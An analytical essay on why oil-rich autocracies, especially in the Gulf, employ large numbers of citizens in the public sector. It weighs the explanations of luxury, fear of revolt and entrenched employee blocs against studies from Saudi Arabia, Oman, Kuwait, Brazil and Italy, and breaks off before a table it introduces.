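The medians fit the theory well. The Gulf governments had more than twenty times as much rent per person, spent far more on salaries and were less violent towards their citizens. Individual countries fit less well. Egypt spent almost as much per person on public pay as Oman, with less than a twentieth of the rent. Rich countries also pay their officials more, whatever the source of their wealth. The OECD members, mostly rich democracies, spent about 2,600 dollars per person on public pay despite having little rent. During these years, Iraq suffered an invasion and a civil war and Sudan fought a war in Darfur, so their scores partly reflect conflicts that a larger civil service would probably not have prevented.

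Ali and Elbadawi also ran regressions on 87 countries over the period from 1970 to 2007. When a country's rent per person doubled, its public wage bill per person rose by about 7%. Their estimate of 0.10 comes from a regression in logarithms, so it means that 1% more rent goes with 0.1% more public pay, although they describe it as ten cents more pay for each extra dollar of rent. The response was about the same at low, middling and high levels of rent, whereas in their model the payroll jumps when rent passes the level at which repression stops being worthwhile.

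Their evidence on repression is harder to interpret. They conclude from the negative coefficient on their repression index that repression makes a change of regime less likely, but the index rises as repression falls. Unless they reversed it without saying so, the result means that less repressive governments were more secure, the opposite of what the model assumes.

The economist Dani Rodrik has proposed a different explanation for large public sectors. Countries that trade a great deal are exposed to shocks from abroad, and their governments may employ more people as insurance against these shocks. Oil exporters trade a great deal, so Ali and Elbadawi added trade to their regressions. The estimated effect of rent fell from 0.10 to 0.06 but remained statistically significant, and trade had a separate effect. Ali and Elbadawi discount the effect of trade because it turns negative when they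 adjust for a country's size and geography. Insurance may still account for some of the pattern.

### When more rent goes with more public jobs

Mata Lorenzo measured public employment directly, as a share of the working-age population, in 138 countries between 1995 and 2017. In the average country, public employment was unrelated to resource rents.

In democracies, especially very unequal ones, she did find that higher rents went with more public jobs. This agrees with Robinson and Verdier, who expect politicians to offer jobs mainly to their poorer supporters, and to offer more of them when private productivity is low and holding office is more valuable. The result depends in part on how she measures inequality.

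In autocracies, public employment fell as rents rose to about 9% of GDP, then increased. Mata Lorenzo argues that it fell because rents help autocrats pay for repression, so they need to please fewer people. Ali and Elbadawi's model can produce a similar dip for some parameter values, because a ruler may switch from jobs to security forces when rents are moderate and back to jobs when they are high. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, although one measures rent as a share of GDP and the other measures it per person.

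Country comparisons can't show why a government hired people, as Mata Lorenzo acknowledges. She finds better evidence in Peru, where a 2004 reform sharply increased the mining revenue that went to municipalities with mines. Those municipalities then increased their staff by about 15%, but public services improved little. Most of the new employees had temporary contracts. The hiring was concentrated among manual workers, such as cleaners and guards, and among directors and officers, who are usually political appointees.

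A patron who wants to be able to withdraw jobs would be expected to use temporary contracts, but a mayor who doubts that mining revenue will last also has an honest reason to use them. One result in Peru goes against the theory. The most unequal municipalities did not add staff as their mining revenue grew, whereas inequality strengthened the link in the comparison between countries.

### Do the jobs win support?

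If rulers create jobs to win citizens' support, public employees should think better of the government than other people do. Khan's *Seminar Summary — Not All Jobs Are Created Equal* describes a test of this by the political scientist Nimah Mazaheri. In April and May 2018, Mazaheri and his colleagues asked about 600 Saudis and 560 Emiratis to rate their government's performance on tasks such as creating jobs, helping the poor and improving health services.

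Among public employees, only those in ministries rated the government higher than citizens without public jobs did. Others, such as court employees, viewed it more negatively. Mazaheri suggests that these other employees see more waste and corruption, and that ministries offer more prestige, security and chances of promotion.

Even the favourable result may have little to do with the job. Ministry employees in the Gulf are more likely to be older, richer, better educated and male, and people who already approve of the government may be more likely to seek and obtain these posts. Respondents in an autocracy may also be careful about what they tell an interviewer. On the other hand, an employee can think poorly of the government and still avoid doing anything that would lose him his salary. The survey is evidence against the idea that public jobs make people grateful, but it is less relevant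 to Robinson and Verdier's theory, in which the job holder supports his patron out of self-interest.

Citizens may also value other benefits more. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, surveyed 812 Qatari citizens by telephone in 2016. They asked each respondent to imagine that the government had to cut spending, and to choose which of two baskets of benefits to keep. Each basket held two benefits, drawn at random from a list of eight, and each respondent chose three times. When the researchers had simply asked people to rate the benefits, people had rated nearly all of them essential.

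Respondents were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a basket of benefits if it included free education, 9 points more likely if it included free healthcare, and 8 points more likely if it included free water and electricity. Government jobs raised the likelihood by only 4 points, an effect barely distinguishable from chance. A social allowance lowered it by 6 points and a marriage allowance by 18. Gengler and colleagues conclude that Qataris prefer benefits every citizen is sure to receive to more lucrative ones that depend on status and connections.

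Jobs could still be useful for buying loyalty, because schools and clinics serve supporters and opponents alike and so give nobody a reason to stand by a particular patron. A ruler might therefore hand out jobs even if most citizens would rather have better schools. But if he needs the whole population to stay quiet, as in Ali and Elbadawi's model, the Qatari results suggest that he would do better to protect public services first.

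Government jobs ranked above both kinds of cash allowance. This might not mean that Qataris would rather have work than money, because the allowances go only to people who qualify and apply, and the experiment did not offer a payment to every citizen.

### The case for cash grants

In *Making wealth sharing more efficient in high-rent countries* (2017), Steffen Hertog, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, argues that oil-rich states should pay every adult citizen an unconditional grant in place of much of what they now distribute through public employment and cheap energy. People would keep the grant if they took a private job, so they would have less reason to hold out for a government post. Citizens without a job or useful connections would also get a share.

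The opening example shows how much a country could gain by replacing surplus jobs with cash. Suppose a country has 100,000 adult citizens, of whom 20,000 hold surplus jobs at 1,500 dinars a month. The government abolishes these jobs and divides the 30 million dinars it saves each month equally, giving every adult 300 dinars. The former officials find private work at 1,000 dinars a month, which raises the country's monthly output by 20 million dinars. But their total income falls to 1,300 dinars each, so they would have reason to resist the reform. The government could buy off that resistance by paying them 500 dinars each instead of 300. They would then lose nothing, and 250 dinars would remain for each of the other 80,000 adults.

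The former officials would have to believe that the government would keep paying the 500 dinars after their posts were gone, and Robinson and Verdier think people have reason to doubt that kind of promise. The officials would also have to compete for those private jobs with foreigners who work for much less.

Few governments have tried anything similar. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Iran began monthly payments to most of its population in 2010, when it cut subsidies. Saudi Arabia combined several cash programmes in a Citizen's Account in 2017, but it aimed the payments at people on low incomes and did not use them to replace public employment.

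Robinson and Verdier's theory can explain why cash grants to everyone are rare, since they reward opponents as much as supporters. Alaska's dividend shows that a government can keep up cash payments for decades when it isn't trying to reward anyone in particular. Concealment is a less convincing explanation, at least in the Gulf, because the Saudi government announced its payments publicly. Ali and Elbadawi's model offers no explanation, because a ruler who only wanted to prevent a revolt as cheaply as possible ought to prefer cash, unless citizens value public jobs in a way the model leaves out.

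The scarcity of grants also fits Gelb, Knight and Sabot's account. A government that hires a few thousand restless graduates every year never has to decide between jobs and cash, and by the time the payroll is large, the people on it have salaries to defend. When Gengler and colleagues asked a second sample of Qataris in 2017 for the most acceptable way to close a budget deficit, 30% chose a new tax on goods and services, 23% chose a cut in allowances, and only 7% chose a cut in public employees' pay.

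## Does a growing payroll show that rulers need citizens less or fear them more?

A government that hires 20,000 people it has no work for may be so rich that it doesn't need its citizens' labour, or it may fear what they would do without a salary. It may also be creating employees it will later be afraid to dismiss. Each explanation fits some of the evidence, and they imply different things about what rulers would do if they could control their citizens more cheaply.

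### Luxury, fear or a bloc of employees

Surplus jobs can be read as a luxury, a sign that the state does not depend on its citizens, because a government that needed everyone's work would have to put people where they were useful. Hertog (2013), in *Back to the 70s*, compares Saudi Arabia with countries that have no oil and estimates that over-employment accounts for perhaps half of the kingdom's public wage spending. Pay took around 40% of Saudi government spending, against 15 to 30% in most OECD countries. If he is right, a large part of the public workforce could strike without any ministry producing less. The estimate is rough, because generous pay also raises the wage bill, and a nurse who earns twice the going rate is still doing a useful job. But even a much smaller surplus would mean that many employees have no leverage as workers.

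On the fear reading, all this is true, but rulers do not pay for quiet they could have for nothing. An idle official costs as much as a busy one, and a ruler with nothing to fear could keep the money, as Equatorial Guinea's rulers have largely done. Surplus jobs therefore show that rulers depend on citizens' acquiescence, and citizens who have no leverage as workers still have some as potential rebels. How much a ruler spends is only a rough guide to how afraid he is, though, because a ruler who grows richer may spend more on surplus jobs without being any more afraid of revolt.

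On the bloc reading, the government's reasons for hiring people matter less than the effects. It may have hired them out of generosity or habit, but they now share an employer and an interest in preventing cuts. People also tend to resent losing a salary more than never having had one. The payroll has then created a new dependence on citizens, which a later ruler inherits whether or not he would have hired anybody.

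All of these readings can be true of one country, but they differ on when governments hire and whom they protect. If surplus jobs are a luxury, hiring should rise and fall with income. If rulers hire out of fear, hiring should increase when threats do, and the jobs should go to the people most likely to cause trouble. If employees have become a powerful bloc, a government short of money should protect them and hire fewer of the people still waiting for a job.

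### Saudi Arabia after the Arab uprisings

Saudi Arabia is a useful test because the government had money to spend years before it faced the threat of an uprising. State spending had grown at double-digit rates for most of the 2000s. In early 2011, protesters overthrew the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. In February and March, the Saudi government issued decrees on jobs, housing and welfare worth about 130 billion dollars, more than its budget for 2007. It planned 500,000 new houses, set a minimum wage of 3,000 riyals (800 dollars) a month for public employees, and offered job seekers 2,000 riyals a month for up to a year. In September 2012, the Council of Ministers announced that the government had hired 299,000 Saudis that year.

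According to Hertog, that was about as many people as the government had added to its payroll in the entire previous decade. The comparison is somewhat exaggerated, because it sets new hires against what was probably a net increase after departures. But fewer than 70,000 Saudis reached retirement age each year, so departures can't explain most of the difference. The timing fits fear better than it fits a rich government simply spending spare money on surplus jobs, because in that case hiring should have accelerated much earlier in the boom.

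The timing does not fit perfectly, however, because by September 2012 attempts to organise broad protests had long since failed, and only the Shia towns of the Eastern Province had seen serious unrest. The Saudi government may have been slow to fill posts it had decided on in the panic of 2011, or it may have kept hiring because it had raised expectations. It also had the money to respond this way. An equally frightened government with Egypt's budget could not have spent 130 billion dollars.

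It is also hard to know whether the jobs prevented unrest. In the Arab Youth Survey, the share of young Saudis who thought their country was going in the right direction rose from 60% in 2011 to 76% in 2012. But the interviews for the 2012 survey covered only 250 Saudis in three cities and took place in December 2011 and January 2012, before most of the 2012 hiring. The decrees may have raised approval, but so may seeing war in Libya and Syria. An earlier episode suggests that a public job does not guarantee loyalty. Many of the young Islamists who protested in the early 1990s were unemployed, but others were stuck in the lower ranks of the bureaucracy, under men who had risen quickly in the boom of the 1970s.

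Winckler (2024), in *Numbers Increasing Dependency Decreasing*, credits Gulf employment policy with helping the six monarchies keep their political systems without violent enforcement, in contrast to Libya, Algeria and Iraq. This doesn't fit Bahrain, which put down an uprising by force in 2011. Libya also casts doubt on the idea that public jobs reliably prevent revolt, because it had a revolution despite belonging to the same high-rent group as the monarchies.

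Luxury is an even weaker explanation in countries with little money. Tunisia had none to spare, yet its mostly state-owned airline, Tunisair, had 7,600 employees and seven working aircraft in 2021, according to Hertog's Economic Research Forum column *Insiders and outsiders*. Including another nineteen planes that could not fly, the airline had nearly 300 employees per aircraft. Hertog argues that Arab governments outside the rich Gulf keep such jobs because they rely on the state-employed middle class for support and are afraid to touch its privileges.

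### Why Oman and Equatorial Guinea treated their citizens so differently

If fear makes rulers generous, oil states that faced a serious threat should treat their people better than those that did not. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) begins by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above 8,000 dollars per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, 159 of every 1,000 children died young in 1971, but only 9 did by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the rate fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed poor while the president's small entourage took the oil money.

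Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil money prefer to keep it, because they do not need a healthy, educated workforce to pay taxes and they suspect that educated people will be harder to govern. They change their minds when an organised movement with mass support tries to take over the central government. Better schools and clinics may then draw support away from the movement, and oil lets the ruler pay for them without cutting the army. A separatist movement does not change rulers' minds in this way, because people who want their own state are unlikely to give up that aim in return for better services.

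Oman's history fits this well. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil revenue began in the 1960s, spent 75% of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3% on health and 0.8% on education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." A rebellion that began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 grew into a Marxist campaign to overthrow the monarchy. When a related group attacked the armed forces in the north in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. Qaboos started building schools within days. The number of pupils had risen from 750 to 10,000 by the end of 1970, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

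But Sultan Said had faced the rebellion for five years, with oil revenue for part of that time, and he responded by spending on soldiers. A threat makes a ruler generous only if he believes that generosity will work, and Oman got such a ruler only through a coup. British advisers, who had considerable influence, also believed that generosity would work. Eibl and Hertog follow the decisions in Oman through British diplomatic records but do not examine Equatorial Guinea as closely, so the comparison illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

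Their main test covers countries worldwide from 1950 onwards. They counted a country as threatened once experts rated the threat from its anti-government movements at 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4. For each threatened country, they used countries without such a threat to estimate how its schools and health care would otherwise have developed, and fitted the estimate to the country's record before the threat began. The table shows the average difference between the actual and estimated outcomes over the fifteen years after the threat began. Equality of access to health care and schooling is on a scale from 0 to 4, and enrolment is in percentage points. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

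| Aim of the movement | Oil income | Health equality | Education equality | Primary enrolment | Secondary enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the central government | High | +0.25 | +0.22 | +9.7 | +15.0 |
| Take over the central government | Low | (−0.01) | (−0.09) | −5.9 | (−0.5) |
| Break away from the country | High | (+0.06) | +0.36 | −8.9 | (+0.4) |
| Break away from the country | Low | (+0.05) | −0.12 | +11.5 | −5.5 |

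Only oil-rich countries whose rulers faced a fight for control of the central government improved on all four measures. The individual estimates are less secure than this overall pattern. The 15-point rise in secondary enrolment is based on nine countries. Separatist threats in oil-rich countries were associated with an even larger gain in educational equality, which the theory does not predict, but that estimate is based on only five countries. When Eibl and Hertog used a different method that treats oil income as a matter of degree, the results for health, educational equality and secondary schooling held up, but the result for primary enrolment did not. The effect also seems limited to threats from left-wing movements, perhaps because these are the ones that demand redistribution.

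Threats do not arise at random, and a country with bad schools may be more likely to have a rebellion. Eibl and Hertog reply that this should make improvement harder to find, because threatened countries would start on a worse path.

The main difficulty in applying this evidence to public employment is that it measures schooling and health, not jobs. The two are related, because a ruler who builds 65 schools out of fear also creates teaching jobs that involve real work, and the state then needs people to do it. Fear can therefore make a state more dependent on labour, though not necessarily on that of its own citizens. Oman was largely illiterate in 1970, so many of its new teachers must have come from abroad.

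Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government kept providing generous services. Eibl and Hertog expect this, because withdrawing a benefit gives opponents a grievance to organize around. A large payroll may therefore reflect a previous ruler's fear, so a sudden wave of hiring is better evidence of present fear than the size of the payroll is.

### Can rulers cut what they have given?

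These benefits have persisted, as the bloc reading predicts, but that does not show that employees have power of their own. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates make a better test, because in both countries most employed citizens worked for the state and foreigners did most private work. Michael Herb's *A Nation of Bureaucrats* (2009) compares their politics. Kuwait had by far the strongest parliament in the Gulf, and it represented citizens on the state payroll. These citizens had little to gain from private business, which paid hardly any tax and employed few of them. Many people regarded parliament as an obstacle to private-sector growth. Emirati citizens had little political voice, and policy served investors, above all the ruling families.

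On Herb's evidence, a large payroll gives employees a common interest but not the means to defend it. Kuwaitis had those means because they could vote for members of parliament who would protect their salaries. Anyone who looked only at the share of citizens in public jobs would have expected employees to be about equally powerful in the two countries.

In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. If only parliament had been protecting public employees, the government should now find it easy to cut their jobs. So far it has moved to tie allowances to performance, but it is still budgeting for new posts. Two years is a short time for reducing a payroll, and the emir may expect parliament to return. Still, he seems wary of public employees even without a parliament for them to elect.

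State employees have also done well in Gulf countries without a strong parliament. Hertog (2013), in *The private sector and reform in the Gulf Cooperation Council*, observes that the region's governments have favored state employees and consumers over business in hard times. Business has few allies among citizens because it pays almost no tax and gives them few jobs. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Saudi government cut construction projects but spared salaries, and in early 2013 Hertog wrote that spending on salaries, subsidies and transfers had been "politically immune to cuts".

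That immunity ended in September 2016, when oil prices were low and the Saudi cabinet cut ministers' pay by 20%, suspended bonuses and pay rises throughout the public sector and froze hiring, according to MEED's *Saudi Arabia takes action on public sector wage bill*. The government planned to cut the wage bill from 45% to 40% of its spending. Public Finance Focus' *Saudi Arabia restores civil service perks* (2017) reports that around two-thirds of working Saudis worked for the state, and that no Saudi government had cut their pay before.

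In April 2017, about seven months after they were cut, King Salman restored the allowances and bonuses. The government cited higher revenue and a smaller deficit, but others quoted in Bloomberg's *King Scales Back Austerity Plan That Set Saudis Grumbling* (2017) thought the rulers were responding to discontent. Reuters' *Saudi Arabia restores perks to state employees, boosting markets* (2017) reported calls for protests in four Saudi cities that same weekend. The king also gave two months' extra salary to the forces fighting in Yemen. The official news agency said the decision was meant to "comfort" citizens, which suggests that the budget was not the only reason for it.

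Both explanations are probably right. Better revenue made the reversal affordable, but the government still had a deficit and could have used the money to reduce it further. Its choice to restore pay first suggests that it took the discontent seriously. The episode can't show whether the king feared state employees as an organised bloc or Saudis in general, because two-thirds of working citizens are on the payroll and a cut to public pay lowers most family incomes.

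In 2020, when the pandemic had cut oil revenue, the Saudi government stopped a cost-of-living allowance for state employees and tripled value-added tax. Unlike before, it did not change course within seven months. Rulers evidently can cut what they have given, at least when the need is obvious and the public is unable to protest, so one reversal does not prove that Saudi public pay is safe.

### Young citizens without state jobs

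A government that is afraid of its employees can also save money by not hiring new ones. Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, argues that Gulf governments have done this long enough to create a new social class of citizens who cannot get a state job and have to compete with low-paid migrants for private work. He links their exclusion to much of the region's unrest since the late 2000s, and notes that some labour organisations representing them have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers.

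This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the fear reading. Young people without good jobs are the citizens most likely to protest, so a ruler who hired people to keep them quiet should hire the young first. Instead, governments have protected older employees who already had a salary, as the bloc reading predicts. The conflict with the fear reading may be smaller if families share their income, because a father's public salary can support two unemployed sons and give all three something to lose. But the arrangement will not last once the father's generation retires.

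Bahrain is an extreme case. In 2022, the median monthly wage for citizens was 733 dinars in government and 462 in private firms, according to Hertog (2023), in *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf*. More than a third of Bahrainis in private jobs earned less than 350 dinars, about 930 dollars. The shortage of state jobs at first affected mostly Shia citizens, but most young Sunnis now have little chance of getting one either. The army, police and National Guard, whose employees are almost all Sunni, account for 55.4% of the public wage bill. Al-Wifaq, an opposition movement with strong roots in the Shia working class, lost its place in formal politics when an uprising came in 2011.

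Bahrain's rulers have therefore spent most of their wage bill on people they trust to control the population, rather than on the people most likely to rebel. If the rulers could not stay in power without the police, they need the officers' work as well as their loyalty, so they may depend most on the jobs that look most like patronage.

The pattern across Gulf countries suggests that young people have been shut out of state jobs because governments have less money, not because rulers fear them less. Hertog finds that the young have lost access to these jobs in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, which have less oil income per person, while Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates have had more money to keep hiring. If Gulf rulers in general had stopped fearing the young, the richer governments would have had as much reason to stop hiring them. Demonstrators in the region have mostly made economic demands,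 with state jobs prominent among them, so the governments must have known about the discontent.

Tight budgets are a weaker explanation in the Emirates, where the government has money but is also moving citizens into private jobs. In April 2026 it extended its Nafis programme, due to end that year, to 2040 and increased the financial benefits for citizens who take private work, according to Semafor's *Gulf countries push nationals to take private sector jobs* (2026). Nafis has brought 152,000 Emiratis into private firms since 2021. *Reforms or deforms* (2025), a study of Emirati attitudes, describes some citizens' anxiety about being pushed out of secure public employment and their fear that the government now does more for foreigners.

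Nafis is poor evidence that Emirati rulers have become less worried about their citizens, though they may have. A government that didn't care how citizens felt could have stopped hiring them and left them to compete with migrants for private jobs, without committing itself to another fourteen years of payments. The Emirati government may have decided that it is cheaper to share wealth with a citizen who does some work in a private firm than with one who does none in a ministry.

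Saudi Arabia has shifted more of the cost to private employers. Since 2011 its Nitaqat system has set quotas for Saudi staff in private firms. In April 2026, the government reserved another 69 types of job for Saudis, including data entry, secretarial work and translation. Many business owners see the quotas as a kind of tax, and some have complied only on paper. In the system's first year, the number of Saudi women in private jobs rose from 77,000 to 202,000, and the number of student workers rose from 26,000 to 97,000. Hertog suspects that much of this increase was "phantom employment", in which firms paid people a little to appear on their books and stay at home.

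The programme has probably created real jobs as well, since Saudi unemployment had fallen to 7% by the end of 2024. But if a government replaces 10,000 surplus jobs in ministries with as many phantom jobs in private firms, public headcount falls by 10,000 while the rulers are still buying citizens' quiet, with the firms now paying for it. A shrinking payroll is therefore weak evidence that rulers fear their citizens less, just as a growing one is weak evidence that they need them.

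### If surveillance and repression become cheaper

If surplus public jobs are a luxury, a ruler hands them out because he can afford to. He would keep doing so while oil income lasted and cut them when it fell, so citizens would have good reason to fear a lasting drop in the oil price. Cheaper repression, for example through better surveillance, would make little difference to public hiring.

The fear reading makes the more worrying prediction that rulers can cut public jobs when repression becomes cheaper. In the example based on Ali and Elbadawi's model, the ruler with the most oil spends 1,800 dollars per citizen on public salaries, because repression would cost him 2,600, made up of 2,000 for security forces and 600 for the salaries he would still need to pay. If surveillance technology halved the cost of the forces, the total would fall to 1,600 and he would switch to repression. Spending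 on civilian jobs would then fall by two-thirds, even though his oil income had not changed and his citizens were no happier with him.

Rulers may not treat jobs and force as alternatives. Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers use generosity and repression together, having found that repression increased after threats of every kind, including in the oil-rich countries where schooling and health care improved. Qaboos still spent 45% of his budget on defence and security in 1975. This is some reassurance that rulers won't simply replace jobs with force, but it concerns what they do when a threat grows, not when repression becomes cheaper. Rulers who use both might still cut some jobs if force became cheaper. Eibl and Hertog's explanation also gives rulers a reason to be generous only while they think that force might fail.

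If employees are a bloc, the effect of surveillance depends on where their power comes from. Surveillance could make it much harder for them to organise against a pay cut. Saudi Arabia restored its employees' allowances after seven months, but a government that could identify the people behind a call for protests might not have done so. Surveillance would be less useful against employees whose work the state needs, because it can't replace an engineer who resigns. Rulers would therefore probably cut the pay of surplus employees first and continue to treat the ones they need well.

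If cheaper cameras and software let a thousand security officers in Bahrain do the work of five thousand, the state would no longer need the work of the other four thousand. But those officers are armed, trained and from the community whose support the rulers most need, so the rulers would have strong reasons to keep paying them. If they did, headcount would not change, even though the state would need far fewer of its citizens to control the rest.

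## Can personnel records show which jobs are patronage?

Personnel records usually contain each employee's name, post, pay and hiring date. Researchers have searched them for signs of patronage in who gets the jobs, when governments hire, what they pay, and whether the people on the payroll exist and come to work. The best studies leave little doubt that politicians give public jobs to their supporters, but are much less informative about whether the state needed the work.

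### Who gets hired

If a government hires on merit, party and family ties should not affect which of several equally qualified applicants gets the job. To check this, researchers need employees' names and qualifications, and separate evidence of their ties, such as lists of party donors or family trees.

Counting supporters on the payroll would exaggerate patronage. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, report that 69% of Brazilian council candidates with a record of formal work held a public job at some point between 1997 and 2014, compared with 19% of other workers. Some of them may have got their jobs through politics, but teachers and clerks may also be more likely than other people to run for office.

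Colonnelli and colleagues used tax numbers to link about two million council candidates and campaign donors to a national register of formal jobs. They then compared supporters of mayoral candidates who narrowly won with supporters of those who narrowly lost. When fewer than five percentage points separate two candidates, luck largely decides which one becomes mayor. Before the election, the two groups of supporters held public jobs at almost the same rate.

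The table shows the share of supporters who held each kind of public job in the four years after the election. Each figure for winners is the losers' average plus the estimated effect of winning. The figures by occupation cover a somewhat smaller group.

| Kind of public job | Supporters of the loser | Supporters of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Any public job | 22.5% | 33.0% |
| Job that requires a civil service exam | 15.7% | 19.0% |
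| Job that requires no exam | 6.8% | 14.0% |
| Manager | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| Lower-level office job | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Teacher, doctor, nurse or similar | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Cleaner, guard, driver or similar | 4.9% | 6.2% |

A candidate's victory in a mayoral election roughly doubled his supporters' chances of getting a job that the mayor could fill without an exam. Their chances of getting a job that required an exam also rose by about a fifth. Fraud in local exams may explain part of that rise, but some of the loser's supporters may not have wanted to work for his rival. The whole increase came from municipal jobs rather than state or federal ones, which mayors don't control.

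The evidence is weak that mayors hire supporters because they share the mayor's aims or because he knows which of them are good. Supporters who had recently switched parties gained almost as much as loyal ones, while supporters of the same party in neighbouring towns gained nothing. Supporters who had brought in more votes or money were more likely to get a job, and many lost their jobs when the party lost the next election. Bazzi and Labanca (2023), in *Campaign Connections*, found that people who work for a winning campaign in Brazil also benefit, mainly through public jobs, especially in places where much of the economy is informal.

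Political ties helped unqualified people most. Among council candidates without a university degree, 4.6% of those on the losing side held a public job that required one, and being on the winning side raised that share by 6.9 percentage points. Among candidates with a degree, it raised the share by 5.4 points, from about 40%. Having a degree therefore still made far more difference than having supported the winning mayor.

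Researchers disagree about how weak these hires are. When Colonnelli and colleagues judged ability by previous private earnings, weaker candidates again gained more, but only 27% of council candidates had the work history needed for this measure. Forquesato (2022) found that the members of the mayor's party who benefited were better educated in most positions but had lower estimated ability. Someone who looked only at education could conclude that patronage had improved the workforce.

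Even a rapid rise in the number of party members on the payroll can have causes other than patronage. Barbosa and Ferreira (2023), in *Occupy Government*, estimate that patronage explains slightly more than half of the growth in politically affiliated employees in Brazilian cities since the return to democracy. Some of the rest may come from employees who joined a party after they were hired.

The same kind of comparison is possible without elections. Until 1930, the British minister responsible for the colonies appointed their governors at his own discretion. In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2017) collected data on the careers of 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. He treated a governor as connected to the minister if both were aristocrats, both had attended Eton, both had attended Oxford or Cambridge, or they were blood relatives within sixteen steps on a family tree. Sixteen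 steps is a very distant relationship, so two connected men may not have known each other. But ministers lasted about three years on average, and a governor could be connected to one and not to the next, so Xu could compare the same governor under ministers he was connected to and ministers he wasn't.

A governor earned about 10% more under a minister to whom he was connected, because he was more likely to get one of the larger, better-paid colonies. He also did his job worse, raising 4% less revenue a year than he did in the same colony under a minister to whom he had no connection, mostly because he granted more exemptions from customs duties. Both differences disappeared after a 1930 reform gave an independent board oversight of appointments.

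Patronage in the Colonial Office affected which governors went where and how hard they worked, but it didn't add governorships. Each colony had one governor, and the British government thought it needed one.

Family ties within the workforce are harder to interpret. *Redistribution Through Public Employment* (Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno, 2001) used a 1995 Bank of Italy household survey. In the South, 49% of employed heads of household whose parent had worked for the state also worked for it, compared with 24% of the others. The North had fewer public employees, but the rate there was also twice as high for those with a parent in public work (36% against 18%). Among the next generation, the gap was large in the South (34% against 15%) and small in the North (13% against 11%). Parents using their influence to get their children hired would produce this pattern, but so would children wanting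 to do the same work as their parents, such as teaching.

### When governments hire

A town's need for street cleaners depends little on when elections are held, so a burst of hiring around an election suggests patronage. A burst after unrest or a rise in the oil price can suggest it too. Researchers need dates of hiring and departure over several elections or booms, because any single burst may be a coincidence.

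In Brazilian municipalities, Colonnelli and colleagues found that hiring and departures rise sharply around elections, most of all among candidates and donors. Where the ruling party had lost, municipalities with more patronage had more staff turnover. An increase of one standard deviation in patronage was associated with increases of 0.16 standard deviations in hiring and 0.11 in departures. The relationship was stronger for office jobs than for teachers, nurses and other frontline staff.

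A burst of hiring does not always make the payroll larger. If a new mayor dismisses 100 people and hires 100 of his own, a researcher who looks only at hiring will see 100 suspicious jobs, but the town has as many employees as before and may need all of them. Subtracting departures from hires would show whether the payroll grew, but not whether the additional employees had work to do.

Hiring dates can reveal why a government created jobs, but they can mislead us about whether it needed the workers. Qaboos built schools in response to a rebellion, but the schools still needed teachers. A boom can also let a government hire nurses its hospitals had needed for years. Oil income, population and demand for public services often rise together, so a researcher would have to separate their effects before attributing the hiring to patronage.

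Steady patronage is easy to miss in personnel records. A government that finds posts for each year's graduates, whether or not it needs the staff, hires at about the same rate every year. Its records would show no burst of hiring, even if half the payroll were surplus.

### What the jobs pay

If a government pays much more than private firms for comparable workers and has far more applicants than vacancies, it could presumably pay less and still fill its posts, in which case part of the salary is a gift. To estimate the size of that gift, researchers need the pay, education and experience of public and private employees, and ideally the number of applicants for each post.

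Alesina and colleagues estimate that public employees earned about 12.5% more than private employees with similar education and experience in northern Italy, and about 26% more in the South. National pay scales gave teachers in Naples and Milan almost the same salary, but private wages were about 19% lower in the South, and many living costs were lower too. Across Italy, the odds that a public employee was looking for another job were about a quarter of those for a private employee.

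A government can have honest reasons to pay well, such as discouraging bribery or attracting able people whose talents don't appear in a survey. High pay also doesn't show how much the work is needed.

The length of the queue for government jobs is misleading where patronage is most generous. Kuwait's large pay premium should produce a long queue, yet the country had only about 12,000 registered job seekers in mid-2025 because the state hires so many citizens. A government that offered the same pay but hired fewer citizens would have a much longer queue and fewer surplus employees.

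### How much of southern Italy's wage bill was a subsidy?

Alesina and colleagues combined excess jobs and excess pay into one estimate for southern Italy in the mid-1990s. They asked how many public employees the South would have had if it had followed the North's pattern, and what it would have paid them.

Let *Q* be the share of southern public jobs above the benchmark, and *P* the share of southern public pay above the benchmark. The subsidy as a share of the wage bill is

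*Q* + (1 − *Q*) × *P*

An excess employee's whole salary counts as subsidy. For everyone else, only the excess pay counts, so *P* applies to the remaining share, 1 − *Q*.

Estimating *Q* requires a benchmark for the number of jobs. The North had about 12 public employees for every 100 people in work, and the South about 22. Measured against the northern rate, roughly 44% of the South's public jobs were excess. Alesina and colleagues also ran a regression on 43 northern provinces to predict public employment from income, age structure, urbanisation and the size of the service sector. They applied the result to the southern provinces, after raising southern incomes by 15% or 25% to allow for lower prices, and found an excess of 43% or 38.5%, respectively.

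Alesina and colleagues estimated *P* in two ways. From price indices for Italian cities, they calculated that southern public pay would have to fall by about 14% to buy the same as northern pay. They also compared public employees with private service workers, who earned 7.2% less than public employees in the North and 24.9% less in the South. By this method, southern public pay would have to fall by 17.7%, the difference between the two gaps, to restore the northern gap. Without banks and insurers, the gaps were 18.0% and 40.5%, which gives a difference of 22.5%, but they report 15.6%. They settled on a range of 11 to 18% for *P*.

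With the middle of the regression range for *Q* (41%) and the middle of the range for *P* (14.5%), the calculation is

0.41 + 0.59 × 0.145 = 0.496

or about half the wage bill. Of every 100 lire that the state spent on public pay in the South, 41 went on excess jobs and about 9 on excess pay for everyone else. The extremes of their ranges give a subsidy of about 30 to 65%.

The table shows how much depends on the choice of benchmark. The last column applies the formula with *P* at 14.5% throughout.

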